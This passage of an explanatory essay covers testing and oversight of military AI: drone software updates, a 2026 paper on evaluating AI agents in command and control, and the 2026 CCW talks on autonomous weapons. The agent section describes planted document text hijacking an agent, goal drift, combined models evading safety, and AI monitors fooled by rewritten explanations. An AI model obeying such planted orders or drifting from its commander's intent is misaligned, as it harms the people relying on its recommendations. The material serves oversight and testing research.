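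In practice, a retrained program will produce different results from the old one on some clips. People have to examine those clips, but they can skip the thousands where the results are the same. The method works only if the clips resemble what the drone will encounter. It also can't replace test flights, because a program that steers a drone changes what the camera sees next.

Legal reviews can carry over in a similar way when an update raises no new legal question, such as one that helps a drone hold its course in wind. Even a change of a few lines of code raises a new question if it lets the drone attack people as well as vehicles, or search for targets after it has lost contact with its pilot.

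Test results can also become outdated without any change to the software, because the season changes or an enemy repaints its vehicles or alters its jammers. A test report therefore needs a date and a description of the test conditions, and someone has to decide when those conditions no longer hold.

### AI agents in headquarters

Testing becomes much harder when the software can choose its own steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. An agent here is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as databases and keeping notes as it goes. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement.

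*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) opens with Agent Network as an example of a promise that may be impossible to keep with current methods. The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They conclude that agents weaken all eight.

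Testers normally assume they can sort a system's behaviour into groups and test an example from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends where to send units. It might recommend moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, or moving the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester could group both under "reassign a unit", test only the maintenance move and miss the disastrous recommendation.

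Testers also assume they know what information a system will receive and which other systems it will be connected to. But an agent chooses which databases to consult, and may gain new tools or helper agents after its approval. An enemy may also plant a sentence in a document and get the agent to treat it as an order, and checking the document's format won't catch this.

Repeated trials are less informative too. An agent can behave differently on identical tasks, and an early difference affects everything that follows. Suppose testers do 300 runs in 30 batches of 10, and the runs in each batch start from the same saved notes. If the correlation within batches is 0.5, the standard correction for grouped data divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent runs. Even if no run failed, the test would show only that the failure rate is below about 5.5%.

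An agent's notes also make its test results go out of date. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of nearby ships and passes it from one watch to the next. It includes its own guesses along with the sightings, and the officer coming on duty can't tell them apart. The stored information changes how the agent behaves, but current practice doesn't trigger a new test because the software version is the same. The agent's goal may also drift, and from outside, an agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence looks the same as one that has misunderstood the commander.

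Testing the parts of a system separately doesn't show how they will work together. Agents planning supplies, strikes and reconnaissance might each produce a sensible plan, but for different dates. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment with two language models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time. An attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43% of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack, not a military planning system, but it shows that a system can be unsafe even when each part is safe on its own.

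The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system. An officer who receives more recommendations as the battle speeds up has less time for each and may approve nearly all of them. Richard and colleagues suggest recording how often officers reject a recommendation, and why.

### What testers can still show

Richard and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support broad claims, such as that an agent is safe to use in a headquarters, but that testers could support narrower ones if testing methods mature. An army might show that an agent works for one specified job in specified conditions, that its results vary within a measured range, and that testers can recognise a bad plan from its steps even when the final answer looks fine. It could also put a separate program between the agent and its tools to block certain actions unless a named officer has approved them.

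The blocking program looks the most promising of these. It can be short and needs no model of the war, and testers can check it much as they check ordinary software. An agent that can't issue an order without approval is safer, even if its reasoning is odd. But this protects people only if the officer's approval is a meaningful check, and the paper leaves the assessment of human supervision to later research, which is a large gap for a system whose purpose is to give commanders options.

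Using AI to judge the agents' steps would save much labour, but the judges also make mistakes. In one study the paper cites, rewriting agents' explanations while leaving their actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to find cases for closer review, not to certify a system.

The paper acknowledges that it tested no agents and inferred most of the problems from how agents and test methods work. It also relied on public documents and a dozen interviews, so the Pentagon may have better methods that it keeps secret. The argument still leaves the Pentagon to explain why a test result should hold in a headquarters six months later. In 2026 the Pentagon was also replacing Anthropic's models with other companies' in its classified work, and tests of an agent built on one model are a poor guide to the same agent built on another.

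### Matching the review to the change

Armies could save time by deciding in advance which checks each kind of change needs. A new antenna might need only a bench test the same day, while a retrained recognition program might need a video comparison and a few hundred flights. A new kind of target, or the removal of a human approval, would need the full legal review. If only one update in ten needed that review, an army that updates every six weeks would average fewer than one a year.

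American medical regulators already approve plans that list the changes a company expects to make to an AI device and how it will test each one. The company can then make those changes without applying again. Richard and colleagues suggest using similar plans for military agents. In weapons, the nearest equivalents are Directive 3000.09's call for retesting after changes and Ukraine's practice of approving modernised versions of drones it has already registered. Neither is as precise as the medical plans, and Ukraine's registration mainly authorises supply.

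Manufacturers would have a reason to describe a large change as a small one, so someone else would need to decide which changes are large. Small changes also add up. Ten updates that each raise a program's failure rate by 0.2 percentage points would take it from 1% to 3%, though no single update looked alarming. Testers can catch this by comparing each new version with both the previous version and the last one that had a full test. For agents, Richard and colleagues propose keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly giving it and the system in service the same tasks, to see how much their behavior differs.

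### Permanent ranges and narrower permissions

Much of the delay in testing comes from booking a range, bringing in crews and setting up equipment. A permanent range with its own jammers, vehicles and pilots could test a new version the day it arrived. Ukraine comes closest to having one, since its frontline units test modified drones and foreign firms can join them through "Test in Ukraine". But the front is a bad place to test how a drone behaves near civilian vehicles such as buses. The US Army has a permanent range at Hohenfels, but it exists mainly to train brigades.

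A test range for software would have to pay its staff through quiet weeks and keep copying the latest Russian jammers, which probably requires Ukrainian help. It should also change its test scenes often and keep some of them secret. Otherwise developers will end up with a program that reliably finds the six tanks on that range but may miss tanks elsewhere.

An army can reduce the testing a weapon needs by restricting where and when it may act. Companies that run driverless cars do the same by limiting them to certain streets, speeds and weather. If an interceptor may act alone only at night, above a set height and against objects flying faster than any civilian drone, testers don't need to check how it responds to tractors, only to objects in the sky. If each set of conditions requires 300 trials, an army that needs assurance in one set instead of five can run 300 trials instead of 1,500.

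Such limits are already common in air defence. The Sky Sentinel's operators go further and seldom use its autonomous mode. Richard and colleagues warn that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road network, partly because an enemy will try to push the system outside its limits. The limits also exclude real targets that appear just beyond them, and commanders under pressure will want to widen the limits.

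### Recording failures and withdrawing versions

Field records can reveal faults that a few hundred trials miss, especially if the army gives a new version to a few units first. Suppose its drones fly 10,000 missions a week, and an update doubles the rate of wrong locks from 1% to 2%. If every unit has the update, there will be about 200 wrong locks that week. If only 5% of missions use it, there will be about 10 wrong locks in those 500 missions, compared with about 5 under the old version. The old version would produce 10 or more only about 3% of the time, so the army would have good reason to pause the rollout and investigate.

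Armies may not learn about many of the failures. Crews have little reason to report a mistake that might get them punished, and jamming often cuts the video just before impact. Ukraine planned a fault-reporting form for its Army+ app, and crews already send complaints to manufacturers, but a complaint that a drone missed is different from a report that it chose the wrong car. American regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021. An army could make similar reports compulsory and protect crews who file them honestly, though this would add paperwork and create a database that would be useful to the enemy.

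Armies also need to act on the failures they record, for example by withdrawing faulty systems, as they already do with aircraft. The US military grounded all its V-22s for three months after one crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight people. Withdrawing drone software is harder in some ways, because the drones may be in hundreds of dugouts, and somebody may have to plug each one into a laptop. AI agents are difficult for another reason, because an error may already have spread to other agents' notes and to plans based on those notes.

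Going back to an older version can also lead to deaths if only the new one could get through the jamming. Whoever decides whether to go back should therefore have both the failure reports and the casualty figures, and shouldn't work for the manufacturer. Armies could make the choice easier by always keeping the previous version ready to reinstall.

None of these measures needs a scientific breakthrough, and armies or civilian regulators already use some form of each. But no force seems to publicly use all of them together on weapons that change every few weeks. Ukraine moves quickly and has reports from the front. The United States has more of the formal rules, but it has cut the staff of its independent testing office.

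### The Geneva conference

States have mostly discussed a treaty within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its members held expert meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a group of government experts. A developer releasing a new version every six weeks would produce about 125 versions between the first meeting and the end of 2028.

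The experts have made some progress on defining autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A drone that homes in on a truck its pilot has chosen would probably fall outside this definition, because a person selected the target. So would Maven and Agent Network, which make suggestions to people. Even a very strict treaty built on this definition could therefore leave out most of the military AI now in use.

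Until this year, the group's task under a 2023 decision was to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument without deciding its legal form (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). Le Poidevin (2026) reported the same day that American and Russian opposition had put an agreement on international rules in doubt.

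The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open negotiations on binding rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots gave its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

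Russia delayed the start of the conference by objecting to its agenda. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the final days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and fits the outcome. By Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. Overnight this became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

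States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to do it. They put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding.

### Why the opponents objected

The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argues that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* also names Israel among the opponents of a binding agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says Russia and the United States oppose one because they want a freer hand to develop these weapons.

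Russia is right that existing law applies. An army that sends out a weapon unable to tell soldiers from civilians already breaks the law, and the commander remains responsible, as a legal adviser to the ICRC told NPR. But the law doesn't specify how long or over how large an area a machine may search for targets unsupervised, or how much testing is enough. Article 36 leaves each state to judge its own weapons in private. Voluntary norms could fill some of these gaps faster than a treaty and would be easier to update, but they would do less to restrain a government that sees an advantage in ignoring them.

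The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and other campaigners were harsher. The outcome was a small advance, because the experts had been working on elements of an instrument and must now draft the instrument itself. A mandate to "elaborate" can also produce a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, at Russia's suggestion, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. But unlike the Geneva group, that committee had a mandate that specified a convention from the start, and could vote if it failed to reach consensus.

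Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did that and had a treaty by 1997. Russia, China and the United States never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still discourage sales and give courts a standard to apply, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join at first.

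The expert group is due to produce a text by the end of 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The CCW's members will then have to decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a protocol. If the members adopt one, it will bind only the states that ratify it.
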